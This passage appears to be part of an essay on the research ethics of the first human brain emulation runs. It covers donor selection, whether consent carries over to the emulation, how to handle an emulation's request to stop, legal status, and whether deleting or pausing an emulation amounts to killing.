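In Sandberg's view, as summarised by Live Science, a destructive scan of a living donor amounts to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of "success". Suppose a volunteer estimates an 80 percent chance that their brain will be preserved well, 50 percent that the scan will be good enough, 10 percent that the model will work, and 50 percent that a working emulation would be them. The chance of success, which requires all four, is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2 percent.

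A small chance may still appeal to someone who is about to die. Buben discusses David Shaw's "Cryonic Wager", which is modelled on Pascal's wager about God and argues that cryonics is a better bet than burial or cremation because it offers a slight chance of living again and they offer none. Buben thinks revival is very unlikely but accepts that nobody can rule it out. A 2 percent chance of living for 50 years as an emulation is worth one expected year. By this arithmetic, a patient with a month left would gain from the scan, while a healthy person with 40 years left would lose 39 expected years.

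The wager is much weaker for the first emulation. If the run lasts ten minutes and is never resumed, 2 percent of it is 12 seconds. The wager also assumes that no outcome is worse than staying dead, but an early emulation might wake up terrified or in pain. A dying person might still volunteer to help the research, or in the hope that a later team will run the snapshot properly. Both are sensible reasons if the person knows that the first run isn't meant to save them.

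People in medical trials often mistake research for personal care. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues called this the "therapeutic misconception" in 1982, after finding that many psychiatric patients in research thought doctors had chosen a treatment to suit them, when the study had assigned it at random. Dying donors would be especially prone to a similar mistake, because emulation does offer the prospect of survival if it ever works. Feygin and colleagues encourage the mistake by telling readers that the first donor would gain "a form of immortality". A recruiter who used those words for a ten-minute run would be misleading people.

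Angela Thornton studied public attitudes to uploading using a website that tells the stories of two fictional uploaded people. Awareness of uploading had hardly changed over the previous few years, but opinions seemed to have become more favourable, and more people said they would upload if their body were dying. Participants saw staying in touch with loved ones as the main benefit, but worried that the technology might widen the gap between privileged and disadvantaged people. This is evidence about an upload that works and goes on living, so it suggests that volunteers would come forward, but not that they would want a brief experiment.

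Researchers could help separate the two motives by asking volunteers, "Would you still take part if your emulation ran for ten minutes and nobody ever ran it again?" A volunteer who says yes is probably consenting to the research, while one who says no should keep their brain in storage and wait.

Buben thinks the case for assisted death before preservation is strongest for people with a terminal, incurable brain disease, because the disease would destroy the brain they want to preserve while they waited for a natural death. He finds no insurmountable objection to it as a last resort. The law is a bigger obstacle. US states that allow assisted dying require patients to take the drug themselves, so a surgeon who pumped fixative into a living patient would be committing a crime. In Hayworth's story, a change in the law allows this. A team could instead start preservation immediately after the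 patient died. The research would then not cause the death, but the brain would go without oxygen for a few minutes, and the emulation might have to live with the damage.

### Choosing the first donor

Feygin and colleagues propose a three-stage selection process. The project would advertise as widely as possible and ask applicants for medical details and a short essay on why they want to be uploaded. Those who passed would take a long and tedious set of personality tests, meant to put off anyone who wasn't serious. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so that the team could see what they were really like and any finalist could reconsider.

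Applicants would have to be between 21 and 65. The lower limit is the highest legal age of adulthood in any country, and the upper one comes from a rule for airline pilots. The scheme excludes people who have had a stroke or a significant brain injury, or who have dementia, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or certain personality disorders. It also excludes anyone convicted of a violent crime. Project staff and their close relatives can't apply, because they might feel obliged to volunteer and their colleagues would struggle to stay objective.

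Feygin and colleagues expect the first emulation to become superintelligent and compare choosing its donor to choosing a god, so they want somebody kind, averse to conflict and experienced in AI research. Much of this matters less for an emulation that exists for ten minutes and may not be able to speak. Their most useful criterion for such a run is that donors should be aware of their own feelings and good at describing them, though they mention it only briefly.

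Living with the team would probably improve a volunteer's understanding more than any form could, but it could also create pressure to agree. After six months of shared meals, a finalist may find it very hard to refuse friends whose project depends on the finalist's consent. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, someone independent must ask for consent when a volunteer depends on the researcher. The project should also keep several finalists ready until the end, so that any of them can leave without stopping the project.

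Feygin and colleagues want the project to support donors for the rest of their lives, because strangers may learn their secrets and opponents of artificial life may attack them. This assumes that the donor survives the scan. A surviving donor could regret the decision but be unable to reverse it, because ethical rules might by then forbid switching off the emulation.

If the scan is destructive, the donor won't need lifelong care, and the money for it should go to the donor's family and to the emulation. The scheme also loses most of its candidates. It selects healthy adults of working age, whom no ethics committee would let a team kill, and it excludes the dementia patients for whom Buben's argument is strongest. Most people who die in rich countries are over 65, so the age limit excludes them too. The remaining candidates would be younger people dying of something that has spared the brain,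 such as some cancers or heart disease. A patient with six months to live may not want to spend four of them in a research centre, so the long stay would have to become a series of visits. Because so few candidates remain, it would make sense to drop the upper age limit and test each candidate's mental abilities instead.

### The people in the donor's memories

A donor's memories include other people's secrets. Feygin and colleagues say that everyone the donor has dealt with would lose some privacy, and that those closest to the donor would in a sense be uploaded too. They suggest asking close relatives for consent and offering them care afterwards.

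Regulators have treated relatives as possible research subjects before. In 1999, a man in Virginia opened a questionnaire that researchers had sent to his adult daughter and found questions about his own health. He complained, and federal regulators later suspended research at the researchers' university for several failings, including that its ethics committee hadn't considered whether relatives were research subjects too. The Common Rule's definition of a subject excludes a dead donor but might include the donor's living ex-husband if researchers obtained private information about him.

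A donor can't get permission from everyone they remember, and giving each of those people a veto would end the project. People may write memoirs without such permission, although a memoirist, unlike a donor, can choose what to include. How much privacy others lose depends on what the team can learn from the emulation. The team might learn very little in a ten-minute conversation, especially if it asks only approved questions that avoid other people.

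The snapshot is the greater danger because it lasts. Nobody can yet read a memory from a map of a brain, but Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation have organised a $100,000 prize for the first team to decode a non-trivial memory from wiring alone. Nobody had won it by December 2025, though the organisers hope someone will within a few years. A family that agreed to the scan because the memories were unreadable might then find that this had changed. The donor's instructions should therefore ban any attempt to decode memories about other people, and the organisations holding the snapshot should refuse access to anyone who won't accept the ban. Psychiatrists, lawyers and priests have promised to keep many people's secrets, so it would be simplest not to choose them as first donors.

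## Whether the volunteer's consent covers the emulation

The donor signs the consent forms, but the emulation undergoes the experiment. Nobody would let one ordinary adult volunteer another in this way. Chomanski compares an emulation with an airline passenger. Both depend on someone else for their survival, but the passenger chose to board the plane, while the emulation could not accept or reject anything before it existed.

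There are three arguments that a run could still be legitimate. On the carry-over view, the donor and the emulation are the same person, so the donor's consent is also the emulation's. On the guardian view, the emulation is a new person who could not have consented, so someone else must decide for it, as parents do for a baby. On the ask-again view, the emulation is a new person with the donor's values and a memory of agreeing, so the team can predict that it will agree and then ask it once it is awake.

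### Whether donor and emulation are one person

In her IEET essay, Rothblatt defends the carry-over view by comparing uploading to plastic surgery. Someone may have many operations on their face and end up almost unrecognisable, and the surgeon needs only their consent. Rothblatt thinks a software copy of a person is an expansion of an existing mind, so any pain or fear in it happens to the person who asked for the copy. She adds the condition that doctors must not harm the patient without some benefit to make up for it. A first brief run would probably fail that condition because the donor, unlike a cosmetic patient, may get nothing in return for ten bad minutes.

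The comparison also assumes that the donor and the emulation are the same person, which is the point in dispute. Face surgery doesn't raise this question because it leaves the patient's brain alone. On physical theories of identity, a person continues only as long as enough of their living brain or body does, so a destructive scan kills the donor and the emulation is someone else, however accurate it is. On psychological theories, a person continues if later mental states depend in the right way on earlier ones, through memory, character and intention, so the donor could wake up as the emulation.

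The philosopher Derek Parfit tested these theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with stories about a teletransporter. In the simple case, a machine on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica from new matter. In the branch-line case, a newer scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages their heart, so they have only a few days to live, during which they talk to the replica on Mars. Many people feel that the traveller survives in the simple case but is about to die in the branch-line case. Yet the replica has the same memories in both cases and gets them in the same way.

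Psychological theories usually deal with this by adding that a person survives only if there is no branching, since one person can't be two people. Suppose the donor died in the scan and the team starts a single instance. On these theories, the instance is the donor, so the donor's consent covers it. If a technician then starts a second instance from the same snapshot, neither has the better claim to be the donor, and the consent no longer covers either of them. It is hard to believe that someone's rights could depend on what a computer in another room is running.

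Parfit concluded that psychological connection matters, rather than identity, and a person can have that connection with two successors at once. This gives donors a good reason to care about their emulations roughly as they care about their own futures, but it doesn't give them unlimited authority over the emulations. Parfit thought that great imprudence could be morally wrong, because people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others.

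People who work on preserving brains also disagree about whether an emulation would continue the original person's experience. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. Asked to imagine an ideal emulation of themselves, 59 percent mostly or fully expected it to revive them and continue their experience, and another 14 percent leaned that way. Twenty-three percent at least leaned against, and one person was unsure. The sample is small and was recruited through a biostasis conference and the researchers' own contacts, so it probably overstates support. The paper also cites a survey of philosophers on the teletransporter, in which 40.1 percent said the traveller dies and 35.2 percent said the traveller survives.

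Neither survey can show who is right, but the disagreement is a reason not to run an emulation solely on the assumption that the volunteer's consent carries over to it. If a team does so and the assumption is wrong, the team has experimented on someone who never agreed. The assumption is also harder to defend for an early emulation than for the ideal one in the survey. If an emulation has lost half the volunteer's memories, it may not be the same person even under a psychological theory of identity.

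### Letting a guardian decide

Rothblatt's other argument applies even if the donor and the emulation are different people. Nobody consents to being born, and she thinks it makes no sense to require it. But parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn, and she proposes that an ethics committee, a lawyer or a specialist psychiatrist could do the same for an emulation. Whoever decides must put the emulation's interests first, ahead of the experiment's success.

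Ethics committees don't normally consent on a participant's behalf. They decide whether researchers may invite people to join a study, and then each person, or a parent or legal representative, decides whether to accept. A committee that did both would be checking its own decision. The emulation's guardian would therefore have to be someone outside the committee whom the laboratory could not replace for saying no.

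The larger problem for the proposal is that guardians can consent to less than patients who decide for themselves. An adult may join a risky study purely to help science, but American rules normally let parents enroll a child in a study that can't benefit the child only if the risk is at most slightly more than minimal. By that standard, a guardian would have to refuse most early runs, since nobody could call the risk small and the emulation would gain little. A guardian could approve a run only by counting existence as a benefit, or once animal tests and partial models had made serious distress very unlikely.

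A guardian could instead ask what the emulation would want, as relatives do for unconscious patients. A 2006 review of 16 studies by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment choices only 68 percent of the time. An emulation's guardian would have the donor's instructions as a guide, but would be predicting a reaction to something nobody had experienced.

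The comparison with a newborn also no longer holds once the emulation can talk. A baby needs years before it can discuss its treatment, while the emulation of an adult might understand its situation within a minute. From then on, the emulation should make its own decisions. The guardian view is therefore most useful before the run starts and whenever the emulation can't think clearly.

### Asking the emulation

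If the scan and the model are good, an emulation should remember signing the forms as if it had happened the day before and still have the donor's reasons for signing. One respondent to McKenzie and colleagues' survey remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would also be enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be unhappy to wake up as one. This suggests choosing donors who already accept the idea of waking up as an emulation, though it doesn't settle whether the emulation is the same person as the donor.

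The prediction could fail because the emulation learns something the donor didn't know, namely that it is the one in the computer. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), people can have themselves scanned and run as software Copies, which can end themselves, or "bale out". About 15 percent of the Copies of old or dying people do so, usually within hours. Every Copy of a healthy young person has done it. One character, Paul Durham, wants to experiment on Copies of himself, so he removes the option from the next one. It wakes with all his memories and plans, but still tries to leave.

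Egan made these figures up, so they are not evidence of how many emulations would want to stop. But the difference between the two groups is believable. A healthy donor who survives the scan gets the results of the experiment while the Copy suffers any harm it causes, and the Copy knows this. A destructive scan leaves no living donor to benefit, so the emulation has less reason to feel used.

Researchers could better predict whether the emulation would consent by asking donors to imagine waking up as the emulation, with ten minutes left to run and no way to return to their old life. A donor who says "I don't mind, because it won't be me" is volunteering someone else, so that answer should disqualify them even if they fully understand the consent form.

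The emulation must be running before anyone can ask whether it consents. If it needs a minute to wake up and another to understand the question, the first two minutes happen without its agreement. The team can justify those minutes only by the prediction and the guardian's approval, so it should ask before starting any memory tests or other experiments.

The team could also cheat without meaning to. Suppose engineers try 13 versions of the model, and the first 12 ask to stop but the 13th is happy to continue. The 13th may be the most accurate, or the engineers may have adjusted the settings until they got a person who said yes. Bostrom and Shulman warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds if someone has engineered it. The guardian should therefore hear about every refusal, including those by versions the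 engineers consider faulty.

The view that a volunteer's consent covers the emulation depends heavily on how accurate the emulation is. Bradley and Saad give the example of Emma, a composite emulation whose donors' enthusiasm doesn't predict what she will want. At first she can hardly be said to have beliefs or desires, so she isn't coherent enough to be asked for her own consent.

### A request to stop after twenty minutes

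Suppose a donor agreed to a run of one subjective hour. After 20 minutes the emulation, which is calm and understands where it is, says it wants to stop. The donor's consent form doesn't cover a request by the emulation to stop.

| Decision | Carry-over view | Guardian view | Ask-again view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the run? | Yes, the donor agreed | Only if the guardian thinks it acceptable for the emulation | Yes, if the emulation will probably agree |
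| Stop at 20 minutes? | Yes, a volunteer is withdrawing | Yes, the emulation can now decide for itself | Yes, it has refused |
| Start the snapshot again? | No, the volunteer has withdrawn | Only if the guardian approves despite the refusal | No, unless there is reason to expect a different answer |

On all three views, the team must stop if the emulation refuses to continue. This is true even on the carry-over view, which gives the donor's signature the most weight. Research volunteers can change their minds, so a team that relies on the donor's consent because the donor and the emulation are one person must also accept the emulation's refusal as that person withdrawing consent.

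A donor might try to prevent this by writing, "I will probably panic. Don't listen to me." Some people with bipolar disorder sign a similar document, called a Ulysses contract, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time. These contracts are defensible because the illness may take away the patient's judgement and the treatment should help them. The emulation in this example still has its judgement, and the remaining 40 minutes are for the researchers' benefit.

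Still, some early fear might pass quickly, and a donor could reasonably ask the team to check whether it has before ending the run. When the emulation first asks to stop, someone could tell it where it is and how long remains, then ask 30 seconds later whether it still wants to stop. If it does, the run ends. A donor should not be able to authorise a longer delay, because the emulation would have to live through it.

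The views differ more over whether the team may then start a new instance from the snapshot. That instance would wake up with no memory of having refused. On the carry-over view, starting it would be like giving a volunteer a drug to make them forget that they had left the study. On the ask-again view, the new instance hasn't refused anything, but it would start in the same state as the one that did, so the first refusal is the best available evidence of what it will say after 20 minutes. If the first instance stopped because its simulated hands were numb, the team could fix the hands and try again, but they would have nothing to fix if it stopped because it hated being an emulation.

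### When the emulation is confused

Suppose the emulation asks to stop, but it doesn't know what year it is, thinks the researchers are burglars, and was begging them to continue five minutes earlier. It isn't competent to refuse or to agree. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient with dementia seems to want something different from what they asked for in an advance directive.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She seemed remarkably happy, enjoying her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painting the same picture again and again. Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any serious illness she got after developing Alzheimer's, and that she now had pneumonia. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a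 sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a whole life good in the person's own judgement. Because Margo could no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, he concluded that respecting her autonomy meant following the directive. He conceded that doctors might have other good reasons to treat her.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Margo's present interests should come first. People who write directives often know little about the condition they are planning for, and may wrongly assume that life with dementia is miserable. They also can't revise their instructions once they find out what it is like. In earlier work, Dresser had drawn on Parfit to question whether a severely changed patient is still the person who wrote the directive.

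Dresser's objections are stronger for an emulation than for Margo. People who fear dementia can visit a relative who has it, but no first donor could meet an emulation. Following Margo's directive would also mean denying a contented woman something that keeps her alive, whereas following a donor's consent form would mean keeping a frightened emulation in a situation it wants to leave. Dworkin's argument could support keeping it there if the donor saw the experiment as the achievement that completed their life. But the argument would then let a dead person's ambitions justify another 40 minutes of fear, and few people would accept that from a hospital.

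Research ethics already treats agreement and refusal differently. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should respect the objections of people who can't give informed consent, but such a person's agreement isn't enough without a representative's permission. The same rule makes sense for an emulation, because continuing despite a meaningful "no" may make it suffer for 40 minutes, while stopping for a meaningless one only loses 40 minutes of data that the team can decide later whether to collect.

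Some people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, say "no" when they mean "yes". A team could check an emulation for this by asking "Do you want to stop?" and then "Do you want to go on?" If it says no to both, its words are unreliable, which is also a reason to halt the run.

Unlike a dementia patient, an emulation could be consulted as it was before it became confused. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes to it. If the team had saved the emulation's state while it was lucid at minute five, they could stop the confused run, start another from that state and ask it what to do. But this creates another instance that may become confused, and it would be guessing what the later confusion felt like, much as the donor was. Its answer might help the guardian plan a later run, but it shouldn't be a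 reason to resume the confused one.

### Whether an emulation could complain about being run

A defender of brief runs might argue that the emulation has no grounds for complaint, because it would never have existed without the run. This is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem. In his example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now and, because she is so young, gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. As long as the first child's life is worth living, it is hard to say that her decision made anyone worse off.

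The objection applies only narrowly to an emulation. It doesn't apply on the carry-over view, because the donor already existed and the run can leave them worse off. It also doesn't justify a run that is bad overall, such as ten minutes of terror, because that is not a life worth living. And it can justify only the decision to start the run. Once the emulation exists, ignoring its request to stop leaves it worse off than stopping would.

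Snapshots weaken the objection further. The girl can't have the same child ten years later, but a team can start the same snapshot then, with a better model and a more comfortable simulated body. The emulation would wake with the same memories and character. If that makes it the same person, waiting would have been better for it, and it can complain that the team didn't wait. Someone could reply that a different model produces a different person, but then a software update might too.

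The objection still needs an answer within its narrow range, and philosophers have given several. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. Even if the child has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, the couple have plainly done wrong. A laboratory that creates someone for its own purposes does something similar. James Woodward defends one explanation, that an action can violate a person's rights even if it leaves them no worse off overall. Bradley and Saad likewise assume that people can wrong someone without harming them, for example by taking an undue risk that turns out well.

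Seana Shiffrin bases her reply on consent. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island but can't land there, so he drops gold bars from a plane. One of them breaks a man's arm. The injured man is better off overall and may be glad it happened, but he can still demand an apology and compensation. Shiffrin thinks it can be right to injure someone without their consent to save them from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks a person's arm to free them from a wreck. That justification doesn't cover injuring someone to give them a bonus. Existence is a bonus, because a person who is never created doesn't miss it.

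This argument makes ordinary parenthood morally risky too, and Shiffrin accepts that. Anyone who finds it too demanding can still use it to see what a team would owe the emulation. Parents usually spend decades trying to make up for the suffering that comes with the life they gave their child. A team that plans to end its involvement after ten minutes has much less opportunity to do so, so it has to take more care beforehand. Bostrom and Shulman propose that creators should treat digital minds in ways that make those minds likely to approve of having been created. They add that this approval isn't enough if the mind is likely to be miserable, because someone could design it to approve of its misery.

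### Contracts and the law

Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation must fulfil a contract that only the donor and the researchers signed, and whether the researchers may end the emulation if it stops cooperating. They leave both questions unanswered.

Existing law suggests that the volunteer's contract wouldn't bind the emulation. If the emulation is a new person, two people generally can't sign away a third person's freedom. If it is the same person as the donor, courts still don't normally force people to do personal work they have promised. They may award money instead, but an emulation has none. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might share responsibilities, as a person today is responsible for what they did last year. That could make sense for debts or crimes, but a research volunteer doesn't owe anyone the rest of the experiment. If researchers threatened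 to end an emulation that wouldn't cooperate, its later agreement would also be worthless, because it would be agreeing under threat of death.

A contract could be more useful for binding the laboratory than for binding the emulation. The donor can make the laboratory promise to limit the run, obey the guardian and stop on request. Many countries let people enforce promises that others made for their benefit, but an emulation could do this only if a court recognised it as a person. The donor should therefore name a living person or an organisation that can sue if the laboratory breaks its promises.

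Present law may not count an emulation as a research subject. The Common Rule protects living individuals, and its drafters had human bodies in mind. A lawyer could argue that a conscious emulation is living in every way that matters, but a court could easily disagree. That argument is harder to make in Idaho and Utah, which passed laws in 2022 and 2024 against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence, because a court might decide that an emulation counts as artificial intelligence. Animal welfare law wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover software. Gizmodo's article on Sandberg's talk describes an emulation in this legal position as a "non-entity" that others could edit destructively.

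Even if the Declaration of Helsinki covers an emulation as identifiable data, it would protect the wrong party. Rules on personal data protect the person the data describe, so the relevant consent would be the donor's, and the emulation's own refusal would carry no weight. The Declaration is also a statement of professional ethics, not a law.

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm, imagines what could follow if the law treats a snapshot as mere data. In the story, researchers in 2031 make the first stable snapshot of a human brain by scanning Miguel Acevedo, a living neurology graduate. For years they share it only with his permission. In 2049, widespread copying without his permission comes to light, and American courts rule that he has no right to control the snapshot's use. Copies of the snapshot eventually live through more than 152 billion subjective years, mostly as workers.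 Acevedo comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted.

The story also shows how the ask-again view could go wrong. Acevedo's snapshot is popular partly because it always wakes up in the mood he was in on the day of the scan, cheerful and eager to help. Each new instance might agree to take part, but it would do so as a young man who doesn't know what the older Acevedo learned. An honest team would have to tell each new instance what earlier ones had gone through, how they felt about it, and whether the donor had since changed his mind.

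### Protections that don't wait for proof of consciousness

Researchers may have to decide how to treat an emulation before anyone knows whether it is conscious. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (Wolfson, 2026) describes a circular problem. Finding out whether a system can suffer may require tests that hurt it, and those tests require its consent, but nobody knows whether it can consent until the tests are done. Wolfson proposes rules based on how the system behaves. He draws on the Talmud, whose rabbis had to settle practical questions about children, sleeping people and oxen without first deciding exactly what each could understand.

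Wolfson's scheme has three tiers. Systems that show no sign of inner experience get the same protection as equipment. Systems that show signs such as distress, stable preferences or attempts to escape get an independent advocate, whether or not they seem to consent. Beings whose consciousness is established, such as people, get the protections of ordinary research ethics. For the upper two tiers, an ethics committee scores the system on agency, capability, knowledge, ethics and reasoning, and uses the scores to decide how much say the system should have and how much protection it needs. If the system's refusals begin to look like those of someone able to consent, the research stops automatically while the committee reassesses the system.

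The advocate and the automatic stop would suit a brief run well. But Wolfson doesn't think researchers should obey every refusal. A system with little agency might refuse because it is confused or because its makers programmed it to be cautious, so he would have the advocate interpret the refusal. This is sensible for a chatbot, which may have been trained to refuse. It is less convincing for a human emulation, whose refusals should come from a copy of the circuits that produce refusals in people. If the emulation is confused, that is more reason to stop the run.

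The equipment tier would be dangerous for an emulation that can't move or speak. Wolfson accepts that his scheme could miss a conscious being that shows no outward sign, but he considers such cases rare and compares them to meditation masters who have trained for decades. Broken speech and movement, however, are among the more likely faults in an early emulation. Wolfson's rule for people who become locked in could fix this: they stay in the top tier because everyone already knows that people are conscious. On the carry-over view, the same rule would put a silent emulation in the top tier immediately. On the other two views, a team could still place every human emulation in the middle tier or higher from the start, because each one copies a conscious person's brain.

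Wolfson's scoring also fits emulations poorly. It gives a system less protection the more say it has, because capable beings can usually look after themselves. A competent adult scores 5 out of 5 for autonomy and 1 out of 5 for protection, while his imaginary AI that shows distress scores 2 and 4. An emulation might understand the experiment as well as the researchers do and still be unable to leave the computer, call a lawyer or stop someone from copying it, so it would need an adult's say over what happens to it and nearly as much protection as a baby.

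## Deleting, pausing or continuing when the time is up

If the emulation is still working when a run reaches its time limit, the team can delete it, replace it with a new instance started from the original snapshot, pause it and store its latest state, or let it continue.

| Ending | What the emulation loses | What it costs | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Everything since the run began; the whole person if the snapshot goes too | Almost nothing | No |
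| Return to the snapshot | Everything since the run began | Another run | No |
| Pause and storage | Nothing, if the stored state is complete and survives | Disks, security and oversight for as long as the pause lasts | Yes, by resuming |
| Continuation | Nothing yet | Computing, staff and care, and more time in which faults can appear | Only in part: the team can stop later, but can't take back what happens meanwhile |

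The only way to recover a deleted state is to replay the run. If the team has kept the snapshot, every input and every random number, a computer that does the arithmetic in exactly the same order will arrive at the same state. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping this kind of record for today's most advanced AIs when it would cost too much to store their full final state. For an emulation, the record is a poor substitute for the saved state, because getting back to the tenth minute means running the first nine again. If the emulation panicked during those nine minutes, the replay may put it through another nine minutes of panic.

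An emulation could also continue at a reduced speed. *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of a society made up largely of emulations, estimates that the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed. An emulation slowed to a thousandth of a brain's speed would therefore cost about a thousandth as much per year, and Hanson expects many to retire this way. It would experience less than nine hours in each calendar year and could hardly hold a conversation with anyone outside. It would also depend on its hosts surviving for a very long time. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that somebody shut the computer down, the emulation would last about 100 years on average and experience about 37 days.

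### Whether deletion kills

If an emulation is conscious, deleting it permanently ends a stream of experience. Whether that amounts to killing someone depends on whether the same person survives elsewhere, and how bad it is depends on what makes death bad.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that even a painless death harms people by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. Don Marquis argued similarly in 1989 that killing is wrong because it robs the victim of the experiences, projects and enjoyments in their future. On these accounts, if each instance is a person, the length of the run so far hardly affects how much deletion harms it. An emulation that could have lived for 50 subjective years loses almost 50 years if the team deletes it after ten minutes, and 49 if they do so after a year.

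The team wrote the ten-minute plan, so it can't use that plan to argue that the emulation was never going to get 50 years. A hospital couldn't excuse switching off a patient's ventilator by saying that it had only booked the machine for an hour. The argument works better when nobody could have kept the emulation going. If the model was certain to collapse in the eleventh minute, deleting it after the tenth takes away one minute.

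Counting lost years awkwardly implies that a newborn's death is worse than a 20-year-old's. Jeff McMahan avoids this in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) with the idea of time-relative interests. How much someone has at stake in their future depends on how good it would be and how closely their present mind is tied to it, for instance through memories and plans. With made-up numbers, a newborn with 80 good years ahead and ties of strength 0.1 has a stake of 8, while a 20-year-old with 60 good years ahead and ties of strength 0.9 has a stake of 54.

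A ten-minute-old emulation is much more like the 20-year-old, because it starts with an adult's memories and plans. With ties of 0.9, 50 years of life would give it a stake of 45. An emulation too confused to plan anything or remember the last minute might have ties of 0.2 and a stake of 10. McMahan's account therefore gives a healthy emulation almost as much protection as an adult, and a badly damaged one much less.

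### Losing only the last ten minutes

Hanson's emulations take a more relaxed view of deletion. Most of them are temporary copies, which Hanson calls spurs, that do a short task and are then deleted. A worker makes a spur at the start of the day, and the spur ends or retires by the end of the day. Many spurs exist for only about an hour. The emulations think of a spur's end as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, describes the same event as dying.

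Hanson is predicting what emulations would come to believe in a very competitive economy, where those who refused to make spurs would lose work to those who didn't mind. His prediction is not evidence that the belief is true. Parfit gave a better reason for it in *Reasons and Persons*. Some sleeping pills erase the memory of the time just before sleep. Someone who took such a pill half an hour ago is having experiences that nobody will remember tomorrow, but has no reason to think they are about to die.

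If deleting an emulation is like taking the pill, the loss depends mostly on how long the run lasted. A living donor has nearly everything the emulation had after ten minutes, but after a year the emulation may have friendships, skills and opinions that the donor doesn't share, and deletion would destroy them.

After a destructive scan, the donor is dead and can't carry on for the emulation. The snapshot contains everything except the last ten minutes, but the person survives only if someone runs it again. If that happens in 2080, the person will have lost ten minutes of memories and, in effect, slept for a long time. So even on the relaxed view, a team that deletes the emulation can say it has done little harm only if someone is likely to run the snapshot again.

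| | Deletion after ten minutes | Deletion after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance is a separate person | Loses about 50 years | Loses about 49 years |
| Same person continues, donor alive | Loses ten minutes of memories | Loses a year of memories, friendships and plans |
| Same person continues, donor dead, snapshot run later | Loses ten minutes of memories, after a gap | Loses the year, after a gap |
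| Same person could continue, donor dead, snapshot never run | Loses about 50 years | Loses about 49 years |

### Treating every branch as a person

The opposing view is that an instance becomes a separate person as soon as its experiences differ from everyone else's. If the team deletes the emulation while the donor is having lunch, the emulation won't experience the rest of the lunch. The sleeping pill is different because the person who takes it is the one who wakes up in the morning.

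Bradley and Saad defend a version of this view in the story of Emma, the composite emulation. Her makers create and delete many copies while they work on her, and Bradley and Saad count each copy as a distinct person. They allow that a person might survive having their memory erased, but deleting a whole copy leaves nothing of that person behind. Destroying a person is normally a serious wrong without a special excuse, such as self-defence. Emma's makers can't claim self-defence, because the early copies are too confused to threaten anybody, and any danger from the later ones exists only because the company created them.

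Reversing the roles makes the objection stronger. Suppose a future scanner leaves the donor unharmed and the emulation runs well. Ten minutes later, a technician proposes to kill the donor painlessly, on the grounds that the emulation has all but ten minutes of the donor's memories. Nearly everyone would call this murder, even if the donor had no family. If losing only ten minutes of memories doesn't excuse killing the donor, it is hard to see how it could excuse deleting the emulation, unless emulations matter less than people. Someone who fully accepts Parfit's view could regard both deaths as minor losses, but few donors would volunteer on those terms.

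McMahan would also refuse to count the donor's future as the emulation's own, because he holds a physical theory of identity.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. While that question is open, a team that is 90 percent sure deletion only erases some memories still takes a 10 percent chance of killing someone each time it deletes a conscious emulation.

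Shulman and Bostrom also point out that death may be bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts short, which would make rapid turnover worse. A thousand ten-minute runs that each end in deletion would mean a thousand deaths. If the team instead paused and resumed one instance 999 times, it would run for just as long without any deaths, but the team would learn less about how reliably the emulation starts.

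### How success strengthens the claim to continue

The team's justification for deleting an emulation is strongest when the experiment fails and weakest when it succeeds. If the emulation's activity collapses in the first second, there is probably nobody left to lose anything. If it is in agony, stopping the run is a kindness. But if it wakes up, makes a joke and asks how its sister is, there seems to be a person with a future, and deleting the emulation at the planned time would take that future away.

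Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that are psychologically mature but very young, and that could live a long time but will probably die soon unless somebody pays for them to continue. If dying young when a long life is possible is a great loss, or very unfair, such minds could have an especially strong claim to the resources they need or to some other compensation. They have in mind an economy that keeps erasing old minds to make room for more productive ones, but their description fits a first emulation at least as well.

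A team that can't afford to keep a successful emulation running also has a reason to overlook its success. It might ask the emulation fewer questions, or exaggerate small faults in the report to make deletion easier to defend. To prevent this, someone should set aside the money for continuing before the run starts. Shulman and Bostrom mention that if people could produce babies every few minutes, prospective parents might similarly have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs.

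Suppose a run has a 1 in 10 chance of producing an emulation that should continue, and supporting it would cost $50 million. A bond that covered only the average cost of $5 million per run would be far too small when a run succeeds. An insurer that covered many projects could charge each of them a little over $5 million. The first project has no others to share the risk with, so it would need to post the full $50 million or make a firm promise to pause a successful emulation and pay for the storage.

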